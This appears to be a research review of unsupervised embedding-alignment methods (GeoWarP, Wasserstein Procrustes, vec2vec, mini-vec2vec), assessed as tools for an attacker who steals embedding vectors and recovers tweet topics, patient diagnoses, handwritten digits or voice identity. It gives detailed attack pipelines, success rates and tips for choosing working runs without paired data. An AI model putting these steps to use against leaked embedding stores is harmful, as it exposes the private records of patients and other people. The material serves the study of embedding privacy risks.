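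In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) use distance matching as the first step of GeoWarP, a method for aligning individual items. They too want to connect image and language models, and they don't discuss theft. The first step builds on *mini-vec2vec* (2025), which matches cluster centres by their similarities to one another in order to align text encoders.

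GeoWarP draws 10,000 vectors at random from each set, sorts each sample into 30 clusters and matches the two sets of cluster centres by solving a quadratic assignment problem. The clusters don't have to correspond to classes. GeoWarP repeats this 30 times with fresh samples and averages the results, so that one bad match has little effect. It uses the average to calculate a rough score for each pairing of a vector from one set with a vector from the other, then uses the scores to match individual vectors one-to-one. These matches are guesses, and because the two sets contain different items, a match can at best link two similar ones.

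Next, GeoWarP applies Procrustes analysis to the guessed pairs to get a rotation. It rotates a fresh batch of vectors, matches them one-to-one with a batch from the other set so that the total distance is as small as possible, and recalculates the rotation from the new pairs. It does this 100 times. If W is the rotation and Tᵢⱼ is positive when vector uᵢ is matched with vⱼ and zero otherwise, both steps reduce the same sum:

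Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ ‖uᵢW − vⱼ‖²

Finding the best T for a fixed W is an ordinary assignment problem, and Procrustes analysis directly gives the best W for a fixed T. Each step is easy, but alternating between them can only improve on the starting point, and a random start usually leads to a poor solution. The matched clusters provide a start that is roughly right.

The quality of the result depended most on how well the program solved the quadratic assignment problem, so Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues looked for a faster solver. They chose an existing program, MPOpt, with an added local search, and compared it with the 2025 solver on the same class-matching problems:

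| Classes | 2025 solver | MPOpt with local search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 30 | 84 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 40 | 389 seconds | 108 seconds |
| 50 | stopped after 5,400 seconds | 417 seconds |
| 100 | stopped after 5,400 seconds | 13,939 seconds |

Both MPOpt and the 2025 solver found the optimal assignment for up to 40 classes. With more classes, MPOpt found better assignments than the 2025 solver, though these were not proven optimal. An attacker with a few dozen classes can therefore expect to find the optimal assignment within minutes, and one with 100 classes can get a good assignment in about four hours.

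The researchers scored the alignment of single items by the share of candidates that lay closer to a translated vector than its true counterpart did. A perfect alignment scores 0 and a random one 0.5. They tested 21 combinations of vision and language models on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and fitted the alignment on photographs and captions that didn't belong together. GeoWarP averaged 0.154 and *mini-vec2vec* 0.223, while vec2vec was generally close to chance. The test used 40,504 photographs, so a score of 0.154 means that about 6,200 wrong captions were closer than the right one. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, scored 0.0006.

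GeoWarP thus places a photograph in roughly the right region of the language space, often close enough to identify its class. The researchers moved CIFAR-10 images into that space and gave each one the nearest class name. On average over the model combinations, 47.4% of the images received the right name. With DINOv2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, the accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 37.3% for the 2025 classifier. A smaller DINOv2 model paired with the language model Qwen3-8B reached 79.6%. Larger sets of classes were harder. The five nearest names included the right one for 30.1% of CIFAR-100 images and 26.5% of ImageNet-100 images, compared with 5% for five random guesses.

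The gain over the 2025 classifier is partly due to better data. GeoWarP learned its rotation from about 41,000 varied photographs and as many captioned scenes before it was applied to the CIFAR-10 images, whereas the earlier classifier had only the CIFAR-10 images. A thief whose stolen vectors represent only ten kinds of object would also lack such varied data. When the photographs and captions came from different collections, GeoWarP's average score worsened from 0.154 to 0.236, mostly because one way of embedding the captions failed on the long descriptions in the second collection.

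Alignment worked best when both encoders processed the same kind of data. Across the ten pairings of five text encoders, GeoWarP scored 0.0002 on one and 0.0000 on the rest, whereas Gromov–Wasserstein matching of individual texts stayed near chance. In these tests, the score after cluster matching averaged 0.103 with one round of matching, and varied widely between runs, but fell to 0.0003 with thirty rounds.

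Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues also transferred labels directly between two sets of laboratory measurements of 2,407 blood cells from one donor. One set covered gene activity, and the other covered which parts of the DNA were accessible. After alignment, the nearest neighbour in the other set had the right cell type for 94.2% of the cells, compared with 91.9% for SCOT+, a method designed for such data. In a second experiment with four cell lines, GeoWarP separated the lines well but, in a typical run, swapped two of them.

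Alignment was close to chance in six of the 14 combinations that the researchers tried across the sciences and language, including tissue slides with brain scans and mass spectra with molecules. All six had a CKA of 0.25 or less, and CKA explained 69% of the variation in results over the 14 combinations. But calculating CKA requires paired examples, so an attacker who has none can't use it to predict whether the labels will be reliable. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues describe a test that works without pairs as an open problem.

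### Linking items that both sets contain

In *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) use distances to find the vectors in two databases that represent the same document. They aim to let an organisation merge databases built with different encoders, and they single out no harmful use in their impact statement. The method needs 15 to 30 known pairs to start from, so it is not unpaired alignment. The two sets must also share some items, though not all, and the method can't label a stolen item that is missing from the reference set.

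The method, Geometric Embedding Hashing, describes each vector by its distances to the known pairs, which serve as anchors, and gives near anchors more influence than distant ones. If a vector in one database and a vector in the other are each other's closest match by this description, the method proposes a link. It repeats the comparison with many groups of anchors and counts how often each link comes up. The most frequent links become new anchors for the next round. In one test, the method found only 2% of the shared documents when it stopped after the first round.

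Chen and colleagues tested five combinations of encoders and document collections in which 30% of the documents were in both databases. Starting from 15 known pairs, the method found between 80% and 96% of the shared documents, and between 77% and 83% of its links were correct. Given the same 15 pairs, a variant of Gromov–Wasserstein matching that allows items to remain unmatched found at most 2.5% of the shared documents.

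The known pairs can also come from an unrelated public collection that the user embeds with both encoders, and the results were about as good. An attacker who can't query the victim's encoder can't do this, and one who can query it doesn't need to align the spaces. The method is more relevant to an attacker who has a few leaked pairs and suspects that the stolen store contains documents they also own. A correct link would then reveal the exact document as well as its class.

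Chen and colleagues favour near anchors because they found that short distances correlate across encoders but long ones do not. In one collection, the correlation between Mistral and OpenAI distances was above 0.8 for similar documents and almost zero for dissimilar ones. Matching classes by the distances between their centres may still work, although the centres are usually far apart, because each centre is the average of many vectors and much of the variation between single documents cancels out. GeoWarP's success with text encoders supports this explanation, because its first step relied entirely on the similarities between 30 centres in each space. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues also found that the arrangement of clusters was more similar across image and text encoders than the arrangement of items within a cluster. An attacker who wants only class labels would therefore do better to compare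 centres than single items.

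## Rotating one space onto the other

An attacker who labels whole clusters gives every vector in a cluster the same label, including any that k-means put in the wrong group. The attacker can avoid this by finding one rotation that maps the victim's whole space onto their own, training a classifier on the reference set, and applying the classifier to each rotated vector separately. Because the classifier learned its boundaries from labelled examples, it may still recognise a 4 that lies close to the 9s.

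The attacker also doesn't need to know how many classes the stolen set contains, and can reuse the rotation for other labels. For example, they could use a second classifier to try to find out which hand each person wrote with, if their own data record it. But a rotation is much harder to determine than an assignment of labels to clusters. Ten clusters can be labelled in about 3.6 million ways, while a rotation of 512-dimensional vectors has 130,816 adjustable angles, so the attacker needs many vectors to fix them all.

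Rotations suit this purpose because they leave every distance unchanged, so classes that are separate in the victim's space stay separate. For some encoders, there is also a theoretical reason to expect the two spaces to differ by a rotation. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) analyses joint-embedding predictive architectures, a family of encoders that learn to give related inputs similar embeddings. Rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change the value of these encoders' training objective, so training doesn't favour any orientation.

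### Fitting the rotation when the pairs are known

With paired examples, the attacker could find the rotation in one calculation. Let uᵢ be the victim's vector for some input and vᵢ the attacker's vector for the same input, both centred and written as rows. Procrustes analysis looks for the W that minimises

Σᵢ ‖uᵢW − vᵢ‖² = Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖² + Σᵢ ‖vᵢ‖² − 2 Σᵢ (uᵢW)·vᵢ

The first two sums on the right don't depend on W, because a rotation preserves lengths. The best W therefore maximizes the last sum, the total of the dot products.

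To find it, the attacker combines all the pairs in one square matrix, M = Σᵢ uᵢᵀvᵢ. Singular value decomposition then splits M into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and a second rotation, written M = ASBᵀ. The solution keeps the two rotations and drops the stretch:

W = ABᵀ

To see why, let sₖ be the stretch factors and Z = BᵀWᵀA. The dot products then sum to Σₖ sₖzₖₖ. Since Z only rotates, none of its entries can exceed 1, so the sum is largest when Z is the identity matrix, which gives W = ABᵀ.

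Suppose the victim's vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the attacker's vectors for the same two inputs are (0, 1) and (−2, 0). Then M has the rows (0, 1) and (−4, 0), which is a quarter turn combined with stretches of 1 and 4. Setting both stretches to 1 gives W, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). W turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 2) into (−2, 0), which matches the attacker's vectors. The attacker can now apply W to any other stolen vector.

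The formula can also return a reflection, which preserves distances as a rotation does. If the two encoders produce vectors with different numbers of dimensions, a variant that Schnaus and colleagues use in GeoWarP places the lower-dimensional vectors in the larger space without distorting them.

### Guessing the pairs and the rotation together

The usual method for an attacker without pairs comes from research on translating words without a dictionary. Word embeddings trained separately on English and Spanish text form clouds of similar shape, so a rotation that lines up the clouds also brings many words close to their translations. In *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*, Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018) look for the rotation and the word pairs at the same time.

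Their method, Wasserstein Procrustes, alternates between matching and rotating, much as the last step of GeoWarP does. For a given rotation, the smallest possible total of squared distances between matched vectors is the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one cloud must move to form the other. The method looks for the rotation that minimizes this distance.

Exact matching takes on the order of n³ steps for n vectors, which is too slow for large sets. Grave and colleagues therefore draw a random batch from each set, match the two batches, and adjust W slightly to bring the matched vectors closer together. They then use a singular value decomposition to turn W back into a matrix that preserves distances, and repeat the whole process thousands of times. Larger batches approximate the true distance between the two sets better but take longer. For English to Spanish,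 4,000 rounds with batches of 100 took under two minutes and translated 68.5% of the test words correctly. With batches of 1,600, the same number of rounds took 22 minutes and reached 76.3%.

For stolen digits, the guessed pairs are useful if most 7s are paired with 7s, since the differences between individual drawings largely cancel out over thousands of pairs. But one-to-one matching relies on each digit being about as common in one set as in the other. If 7s made up 30% of the victim set but only 10% of the reference set, at least two thirds of the victim's 7s would have to be matched with other digits.

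In the translation tests, the lack of a dictionary made little difference to accuracy when the languages were similar. After a final refinement, the method found the right Spanish word for 82.8% of the English test words, compared with 82.7% for a rotation fitted with a bilingual dictionary. For English to Russian, the method scored 43.7%, compared with 51.3% for the rotation fitted with a dictionary.

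Grave and colleagues also had to correct for hubs, which are points that lie unusually close to many others in a high-dimensional space. An attacker who copies the label of the nearest reference vector would give a hub's label to too many stolen items. A standard correction lowers hubs' similarity scores. Before the final refinement, it raised accuracy from 77.2% to 79.8% for Spanish and from 32.6% to 37.5% for Russian.

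### Recovering the digits

In 2024, Thebaud and colleagues compared several ways of finding the rotation on stolen handwriting embeddings. They used 21,740 digits drawn by 376 people, including 5,850 digits from the telecoms company Orange's private collection. As in the 2020 attack, they divided the people at random into four separate groups and gave both sides LSTMs of the same design. The LSTMs processed each drawing forwards and backwards and converted it into 512 numbers.

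The researchers rotated each stolen embedding into the attacker's space and used a decoder to redraw the digit. A digit counted as recovered if the attacker's classifier gave the redrawn digit the same label as the original drawing. An impersonation counted as successful if the redrawn digit was similar enough to the original for a verification system to accept it as the same person's handwriting. They ran the system at its equal error rate, where it accepts 12.72% of ordinary impostors, and at a stricter setting, where it accepts 1%.

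| Alignment | Digit recovered | Accepted at the 12.72% setting | Accepted at the 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.45% | 1.04% | 0.02% |
| Procrustes on ten cluster centres | 68.14% | 8.34% | 0.00% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 70.91% | 23.61% | 0.01% |
| Wasserstein Procrustes | 77.38% | 54.64% | 0.55% |
| Procrustes on true pairs | 77.14% | 81.40% | 6.06% |
| No alignment needed (one encoder) | 78.51% | 95.62% | 67.88% |

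The second and third rows use the clusters from the density-matching attack. Their ten centres were enough to recover about two thirds of the digits. Wasserstein Procrustes did better because it fits the rotation to thousands of vectors, and it was not given the number of classes.

To fit the rotation on true pairs, the researchers passed the reference drawings through both encoders, which a real attacker couldn't do without access to the victim's encoder. The resulting rotation was the best they could calculate, yet it recovered no more digits than the one found without pairs. The difference of 0.24 percentage points is smaller than the chance variation to expect from about 5,400 stolen drawings. So the lack of pairs did not limit digit recovery in this experiment.

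Most of the remaining errors seem to come from the decoder. Even when the embeddings came from the attacker's own encoder and needed no rotation, the classifier failed on 21.49% of the redrawn digits, an accuracy of 78.51%. That figure is uncertain, because the paper also reports 85.44% for what appears to be the same test. If the higher figure is right, rotation lowers accuracy by about eight percentage points, but the comparison between guessed and true pairs still holds because both used the same decoder.

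An attacker who wants only the labels can skip the redrawing and apply the encoder's final classification layer directly to the rotated vectors. Thebaud and colleagues don't report the accuracy of this simpler attack, but it would probably exceed 77%, since the attacker's encoder correctly classified 96.22% of the drawings in the reference set.

### Why the writer is harder to recover than the digit

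Using the true pairs raised the acceptance rate for impersonation from 54.64% to 81.40%. A likely reason is that an encoder trained to distinguish digits places different digits far apart, but places two people's 7s much closer together. A small error in the rotation can then leave a 7 among the 7s but move it from one person's style to another's.

The guessed pairs also contain no information about individual writers. The victim set and the reference set come from different people, so the method can only match one person's 7 with someone else's. These pairs help align the digits but not the finer differences in handwriting. True pairs link two embeddings of the same drawing, so they also determine the rotation in the directions that encode those differences.

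Even with true pairs, only 6.06% of redrawn digits passed the stricter check, compared with 67.88% when no alignment was needed. No rotation could close this gap, which suggests the two spaces differ by more than a rotation. Thebaud and colleagues conclude that better impersonation will require non-linear maps, such as those vec2vec learns.

They repeated the experiment with voices, using two speaker recognition encoders of the same design trained on different people. The stolen and reference embeddings came from separate halves of a collection of 1,251 celebrities' voices. A voice conversion system then produced speech from the stolen embeddings. At the setting where the victim's system accepts 1% of ordinary impostors, it accepted 6.09% of this speech without alignment, 90.81% after alignment with Wasserstein Procrustes, and 96.72% after alignment with a rotation fitted on true pairs.

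*On the invertibility of a voice privacy system using embedding alignement* (2021) applies the same algorithm to a system that disguises speakers' voices. The attacker recovers no labels in this case, but the result shows that the method can find a useful rotation even when the two sets have no speaker in common.

Thebaud and colleagues used encoders of identical design throughout, so their results don't show how well a rotation works between unrelated designs.

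### Settling on the wrong rotation

The alternation can stop at a rotation that is completely wrong. If the current rotation puts the victim's 4s near the attacker's 7s, the matching step pairs them, and the next rotation moves them closer together. Each step reduces the total distance, so nothing in the procedure reveals the mistake.

Grave and colleagues measured how much the starting point matters. They trained pairs of English word embeddings that differed in random seed, training text, the amount of context around each word or the training algorithm. Starting from a random rotation, the method correctly matched 39% to 70% of the words, depending on the pair. With a better start, it matched at least 98.5%.

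They found this starting point by solving a simplified version of the quadratic assignment problem that allows fractional matches. Solving it for all the words would take too long, so for translation they used only the 2,500 most frequent words in each language, many of which are likely to be translations of one another. Stolen embeddings generally don't come with a frequency ranking, so the attacker can't choose two small samples that correspond so well.

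Treating all pairs as equally likely gives the attacker no starting point, because the centred vectors sum to zero, which makes M zero too. Schnaus and colleagues tried several alternatives on two text encoders. On their scale, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random, matching the directions in which each set varies most scored 0.503, and comparing each text's pattern of similarities scored 0.499. Matching cluster centres scored between 0.070 and 0.082 with a simple solver and 0.000 with a better one.

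With that last starting point, the text encoders were aligned before any alternation. For one image encoder paired with a language model, the alternation improved the score from 0.076 to 0.020.

### Mirror images

A rotation can also align the right directions but reverse some of them. Suppose that four victim vectors have the values −1, −1, −1 and 3 along one direction, and that four reference vectors have the same values. If the current map reverses this direction, the victim values become 1, 1, 1 and −3. The closest matching pairs the −3 with a −1, two of the 1s with the other −1s, and the last 1 with the 3. The products of the paired values add up to 3 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 4. Because this sum is positive, Procrustes analysis leaves the direction reversed, and the next round produces the same pairs.

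Requiring W to be a true rotation doesn't prevent such errors. Reversing two directions at once is itself a rotation, by 180 degrees.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, found a way to detect many of these reversals without pairs. Reversing a direction changes the matching but not the distances within each set. In the example, the reversed −3 is 4 away from each of the other three victim values, while its partner, a −1, is 0 away from two of the other reference values. Over the six pairs of items, the squared differences between corresponding distances add up to 64, compared with 0 in the correct orientation.

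Their method takes the ten directions in which the mapped vectors vary most and tries every combination of reversals, for a total of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign patterns. For each pattern, it matches up to 1,500 items from each set one-to-one and calculates the Gromov–Wasserstein loss, here the average squared difference between corresponding distances in the two sets. It then keeps the pattern with the lowest loss. Testing all 1,024 patterns took 27 seconds.

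This works only if the data are skewed, extending further on one side of the average than on the other. If the four values were −3, −1, 1 and 3, reversing them would give the same four values, and the loss would be zero either way. To confirm that skewness matters, Sun and colleagues made their data symmetrical by reversing a random half of the items. The method had corrected all four mirrored maps of CT scans before this change, but only one of three afterwards.

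They tested the method on alignments between images or sounds and the texts that describe them. They counted a map as mirrored if the best sign pattern improved its score by more than 0.1, and as corrected if the method achieved more than half of that improvement.

| Collection | Runs | Mirrored | Corrected without pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans and reports | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Chest X-rays and reports | 18 | 3 | 3 |
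| Sound clips and captions | 24 | 12 | 1 |
| Photographs and captions (Flickr30k) | 18 | 3 | 0 |

The method corrected all seven mirrored maps of medical images but only one of the other 15. For the CT scans, the researchers also measured how well the maps identified 18 medical findings, using the probability that a scan with a finding ranks above one without it. Guessing scores 0.5. In the final configuration, all three maps were mirrored and averaged 0.35, so an attacker using one would have got worse labels than by guessing. Choosing the signs by the loss raised the average to 0.69, compared with 0.64 when the researchers set each sign using paired data.

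These corrections followed a step that an attacker without pairs couldn't carry out. Wasserstein Procrustes alone had failed on all four collections in the table. In the CT scans, for example, the directions shared by images and reports accounted for at most 10.5% of the variation between images, so other differences dominated the matching. Sun and colleagues used paired examples to identify the shared directions and stretched them eight-fold before running the alignment again. Without the stretching, between 39% and 47% of the wrong candidates were closer than the right one, even with the best of the 1,024 sign patterns, chosen using true pairs.

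## Learning to translate between text encoders

A rotation preserves all distances, so it can't correct for differences in how two encoders space the same items. A neural network can, because it can stretch one part of a space and compress another. Jha and colleagues' vec2vec (NeurIPS 2025) trains such networks without paired examples. They also measured how many tweet topics and diagnoses an attacker could infer from the translated vectors, so their study is the most direct evidence on label recovery from text.

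### The parts of the translator

vec2vec has five small networks. Two input adapters, Aᵤ for the victim's vectors and Aᵥ for the attacker's, carry vectors from each encoder into a new latent space that both sides share. A network S then processes every vector in the same way, whichever encoder it came from. Two output adapters, Bᵤ and Bᵥ, carry the result back out. A victim vector u becomes a vector in the attacker's space by entering through one side's adapter and leaving through the other's, and an attacker's vector v takes the opposite route:

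F(u) = Bᵥ(S(Aᵤ(u)))

F′(v) = Bᵤ(S(Aᵥ(v)))

The output adapters can also map a vector back to its original embedding space, giving R(u) = Bᵤ(S(Aᵤ(u))) and R′(v) = Bᵥ(S(Aᵥ(v))). These should equal u and v, respectively.

All five networks are multilayer perceptrons, in which every number in a layer can affect every number in the next. The order of the numbers in an embedding has no meaning, so there is no reason to look for patterns among neighbouring numbers, as networks that translate images usually do with pixels.

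### What the training minimises

vec2vec's training minimizes four quantities, called losses, none of which requires paired examples. If pairs were available, training could simply reduce the distance between F(u) and the attacker's vector for the same text.

The adversarial loss pushes translated vectors into the regions where the attacker's encoder puts real ones. A separate network, the discriminator D, receives real and translated vectors and outputs the probability that each one is real. The standard form of the loss is

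L(D, F) = E[log D(v)] + E[log(1 − D(F(u)))]

where E stands for the average over the vectors. Training the discriminator raises this value, because D gets better at separating real vectors from translated ones. Training the translator lowers it again. vec2vec has one discriminator for each encoder's space and two for the shared latent space, where the vectors from both encoders should form the same cloud. The full adversarial loss is the sum over all four.

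The reconstruction loss keeps the adapters from discarding information:

L_rec = E‖R(u) − u‖² + E‖R′(v) − v‖²

The cycle-consistency loss does the same for translation. If two different patient notes had the same translation, the return trip couldn't recover both of them, and the loss would rise:

L_cyc = E‖F′(F(u)) − u‖² + E‖F(F′(v)) − v‖²

These three losses still allow a consistent mix-up. Suppose the translator puts notes about heart disease where the attacker's encoder puts notes about fractures, and the other way round. If the two groups have the same size and shape, the cloud as a whole looks right, and the return trip undoes the swap. But the heart notes would now be at the wrong distance from the notes about strokes. The fourth loss, which Jha and colleagues call vector space preservation, is there to keep such relations intact. For a batch of b vectors from each side, Jha and colleagues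 write it as

L_dist = (1/b²) Σᵢⱼ [(uᵢ·uⱼ − F′(vᵢ)·F′(vⱼ))² + (vᵢ·vⱼ − F(uᵢ)·F(uⱼ))²]

This formula is odd if taken literally, because uᵢ and vᵢ come from different texts. There is no reason for uᵢ·uⱼ to equal the dot product of two translated vectors that only share the same positions in the batch. Comparing uᵢ·uⱼ with F(uᵢ)·F(uⱼ), the same two items before and after translation, would fit the stated purpose, so the printed version may be a notation error.

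Training minimises a weighted sum of the four losses.

### Labelling by the names of the classes

The attacker reads off a label by embedding the name of each class with their own encoder g and choosing the name closest to the translated vector:

ŷ = argmaxₖ cos(F(u), g(nameₖ))

Because this takes only a list of names, the attacker can also look for rare classes they have no examples of. Jha and colleagues mention "alveolar periostitis", a dental condition that does not appear in vec2vec's training data.

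This method's weakness is that the vector for a class's name may not lie at the centre of the class. A tweet about last night's match may be closer to other chatty tweets than to the word "sports", which helps explain why even the correct vectors often gave the wrong topic. An attacker with labelled tweets could train a classifier on them and apply it to the translated vectors. That would probably work better, but Jha and colleagues didn't try it.

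### Translating Wikipedia text

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. The two encoders embedded separate sets of a million short passages each. To test each translator, they translated the vectors of other passages and looked for each one's true counterpart among 8,192 candidates.

When the two encoders had different backbones, the true counterpart was the closest candidate for 82% to 100% of the passages, depending on the encoders, and its average rank was never worse than 2.9. For comparison, Jha and colleagues tested several matching methods on an easier task, with the same passages on both sides. Gromov–Wasserstein matching did best of these for different backbones, but it almost never ranked the true counterpart first. The counterpart's average rank was between 2,664 and 3,888, where random guessing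 would give about 4,096.

The average cosine similarity between translated and true vectors would not have shown this difference. Between GTR and E5, the average was 0.83 for both methods, although vec2vec found 84% of the counterparts and Gromov–Wasserstein matching found almost none. According to *mini-vec2vec*, a component common to all texts makes up roughly 30% to 70% of the length of these encoders' vectors, so even unrelated texts have similar vectors.

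Vec2vec had mixed results with less similar encoders. Between GTE and Qwen, which is about 37 times the size of GTE, it found 92% of the counterparts in one direction and 88% in the other, though among only 1,024 candidates and after 20 days of training. It did much worse with CLIP, finding between 0% and 35% of the counterparts when translating into CLIP's space and between 0% and 72% when translating out of it.

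### Tweet topics and diagnoses

To test label recovery, Jha and colleagues applied the same translators to 800 tweets and 8,192 patient records. The table averages their results over the 14 combinations of encoders with different backbones and the six in which both encoders are built on BERT. It gives top-1 accuracy for the 19 tweet topics and top-10 accuracy for the 2,673 disease descriptions. The last column shows the accuracy the attacker would get with each text's true vector in the attacker's own space.

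| Hidden texts | Backbones | Untranslated | Translated by vec2vec | True vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Different | 11% | 30% | 29% |
| Tweets | Both BERT | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Patient records | Different | 9% | 20% | 89% |
| Patient records | Both BERT | 66% | 53% | 98% |

On tweets, the translated vectors were as useful as the true ones. Accuracy ranged from 24% to 38% across the 20 combinations, and the labelling method limited it, not the translation.

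The results on patient records are much weaker. Accuracy ranged from 9% to 90%, but the 90% overstates what translation adds. It comes from translating Stella's vectors into GTE's space. Both encoders are built on BERT, and the untranslated vectors scored 98%. Translation lowered accuracy for all six pairs of encoders with the same backbone. For the 14 pairs with different backbones, where an attacker would need translation, accuracy ranged from 9% to 36%, and in two of them translation did no better than leaving the vectors alone.

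Part of the loss comes from using translators trained on Wikipedia text. Between encoders with different backbones, the translated vector was closest to the correct match for 1% to 60% of the patient records, compared with 53% to 100% of the tweets, which had only 800 candidates. Patient records are written in similar language and their vectors probably lie close together, so a small error is enough to confuse one record with another.

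Accurate matching doesn't guarantee accurate labels either. When records were translated from GTE to Stella, practically every one was closest to its true counterpart, yet label accuracy was 68%, compared with 96% for the true vectors. This is likely because matching only requires a translated record to be closer to its counterpart than to other records. The disease names are short phrases that may lie in a different region from the records, and if translation shifts all the records slightly in one direction, the nearest name can change. A classifier trained on real medical notes might be less sensitive to such a shift.

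An attacker can also try to reconstruct the text and read the topic from that. Jha and colleagues ran an existing inversion method on the translated vectors of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. For the best combination of encoders, the language model GPT-4o judged that 80% of the reconstructions leaked information about the original emails. This was a lenient test, since leaking any information at all counted. The reconstructions were garbled, but one for an email about approving an expense report mentioned an upcoming expense statement, which would be enough to sort the email into the right folder.

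### Runs that fail

vec2vec is difficult to train. Jha and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured translation from GTE to GTR, for which the complete version found 91% of the counterparts. Without the distance loss, the cycle-consistency loss or the latent discriminators, it found practically none. It also found none when they left out the tuning of its settings.

These comparisons are less conclusive than they look, because the complete method often fails too. In a test of 15 random starts for a pair of encoders with different backbones, only three runs found at least 80% of the counterparts within ten passes over the data. For a pair with the same backbone, 14 of 15 did. The paper counts 25 fully trained models, which seems to leave one run for each ablation, so some of the ablations' failures might be due to unlucky random starts.

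For their main results, Jha and colleagues trained from several starts and kept the best. If each start has a one-in-five chance of success, ten starts give an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. A full training run took between one and seven days on a graphics processor, so the computing is affordable. Recognising the successful run is harder. Jha and colleagues could measure their results against the true counterparts, but they don't describe a way of choosing that a thief could use.

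Schnaus and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with the same five encoders and 250,000 Natural Questions passages for each side. They averaged the results of five runs, arguing that an attacker couldn't pick out the best one. On their scale from 0 (perfect) to 0.5 (random), vec2vec averaged 0.41. It was at or near chance for five of the ten encoder pairs, and its best score was 0.14.

Instability explains much of the gap between the two studies, but perhaps not all. Jha and colleagues reported that the true counterpart always ranked first when vec2vec translated from Stella to GTE, while in the re-run its average rank was 1,143 out of 8,192. These encoders share a backbone, and the test with 15 starts suggests that translation between such pairs should usually succeed. The re-run used a quarter of the data, which may have contributed, although vec2vec worked with even less on one side in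 the original study. Until someone finds the cause, the original accuracies are better read as what vec2vec can achieve than as what an attacker should expect.

### A linear map in ten minutes

The instability matters less because a simpler method solves the same translation problem. In *mini-vec2vec*, the independent researcher Guy Dar replaced the networks and discriminators with a single matrix W that is close to a rotation.

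The method first sorts each side's vectors into 20 clusters and matches the centres across the two sides by comparing the similarities between centres within each side, a step that GeoWarP later adapted. Repeating this 30 times yields 600 matched pairs of centres, some of them wrong. The method then describes every vector by its similarities to the 600 centres on its own side. Because the centres are matched, these descriptions are comparable across the two spaces. Moschella and colleagues use similarities to anchor words in much the same way, but here the matches between anchors are guesses. The method next pairs each victim vector with the average of the 50 reference vectors that have the most similar descriptions. Averaging makes sense because the two sets have no text in common. Procrustes analysis of these pairs gives the first W.

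A refinement step then rotates a sample of 10,000 victim vectors, pairs each one with the average of its 50 nearest reference vectors, and computes a new rotation from these pairs. The method moves W halfway towards it:

W ← ½W + ½W_new

It repeats this up to 100 times. It then sorts the victim vectors into 500 clusters, rotates their centres into the reference space, and uses them as the starting points for clustering the reference vectors. It uses the two sets of 500 centres to make a final correction. One pass of this clustering step improved the result, but further passes made it slightly worse.

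Dar used 60,000 Natural Questions sentences, held back 8,192 for testing and split the rest between the two encoders, about 26,000 each. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. On the 20 combinations that Jha and colleagues tested, the method found 96% to 100% of the counterparts, and the accuracy barely changed over three runs. Schnaus and colleagues confirmed this in their re-run, where *mini-vec2vec* scored 0.0000 on eight of the ten combinations.

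So translation between these encoders doesn't require the ability to bend the space. With the common component removed, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.49 to 0.71 with their counterparts, but they were close enough to be the nearest of 8,192. Dar didn't test label recovery, so it is unknown whether that is close enough to recover labels. The patient records that vec2vec translated from GTE to Stella are a reason for caution.

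The method occasionally fails. With 20 clusters it often gave a poorer result between GTR and GTE, so Dar raised the number to 30 for that pair, which made failures rarer but didn't eliminate them. In Dar's tests, a failed run still found about 90% of the counterparts. But when Schnaus and colleagues re-ran the method, the average rank for GTR to GTE was 20.6, with a large spread between runs.

### Choosing a run without pairs

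Dar knew when to change the number of clusters because the test sentences had known counterparts. An attacker without known counterparts could partly make up for this by practising on two encoders of their own, treating one as the victim's, to find settings that work reliably before turning to the stolen vectors. They would still have to judge the final run without known counterparts to check it against.

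Two other studies from 2026 suggest that unpaired data can help identify the good run, although Schnaus and colleagues write that nothing in such data does. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* applies GeoWarP to images and texts. In all six cases examined, the most accurate of five runs was the one that best met the method's own objective on unpaired data. Six cases are few, and the successful runs there were only moderately accurate, but computing the objective takes no extra work.

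*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) uses *mini-vec2vec* to align embeddings of different people's brain activity and finds that the result is sensitive to how the clustering starts. It therefore computes several candidate rotations for each pair of people and keeps the ones that agree with one another, so that going from one person's space to another's through a third gives about the same result as going directly.

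The stolen vectors come from one encoder, but the thief can use any number of reference encoders. They could align the stolen vectors separately with two of their own encoders, whose relation to each other they can measure exactly by running the same texts through both. If both alignments are right, mapping a stolen vector directly into the second encoder's space should give the same result as mapping it into the first encoder's space and translating it from there. Two failed alignments would be unlikely to agree by chance, but the check would miss a mistake that both encoders make likely.

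Using several encoders can also improve the alignment itself. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) aligned image encoders with text encoders. Aligning one image encoder with one text encoder failed in 68 of 105 runs. They then combined all the image encoders into one space and all the text encoders into another, aligned the two spaces, and used that alignment to derive the map for each pair of encoders. Every pair aligned, and the average error, on the same scale as above, fell from 0.146 to 0.010. Yin and colleagues pooled encoders on both sides, but a thief could pool them only on the reference side, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

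### What a thief would train on

In their experiments, Jha and colleagues give the attacker more data than the theft would supply. They trained each translator using the victim encoder's embeddings of a million Natural Questions passages, which come from Wikipedia, and then applied it to tweets and patient records. A thief who stole only a hospital's vectors would have no embeddings of Wikipedia text from the hospital's encoder and no way to make them.

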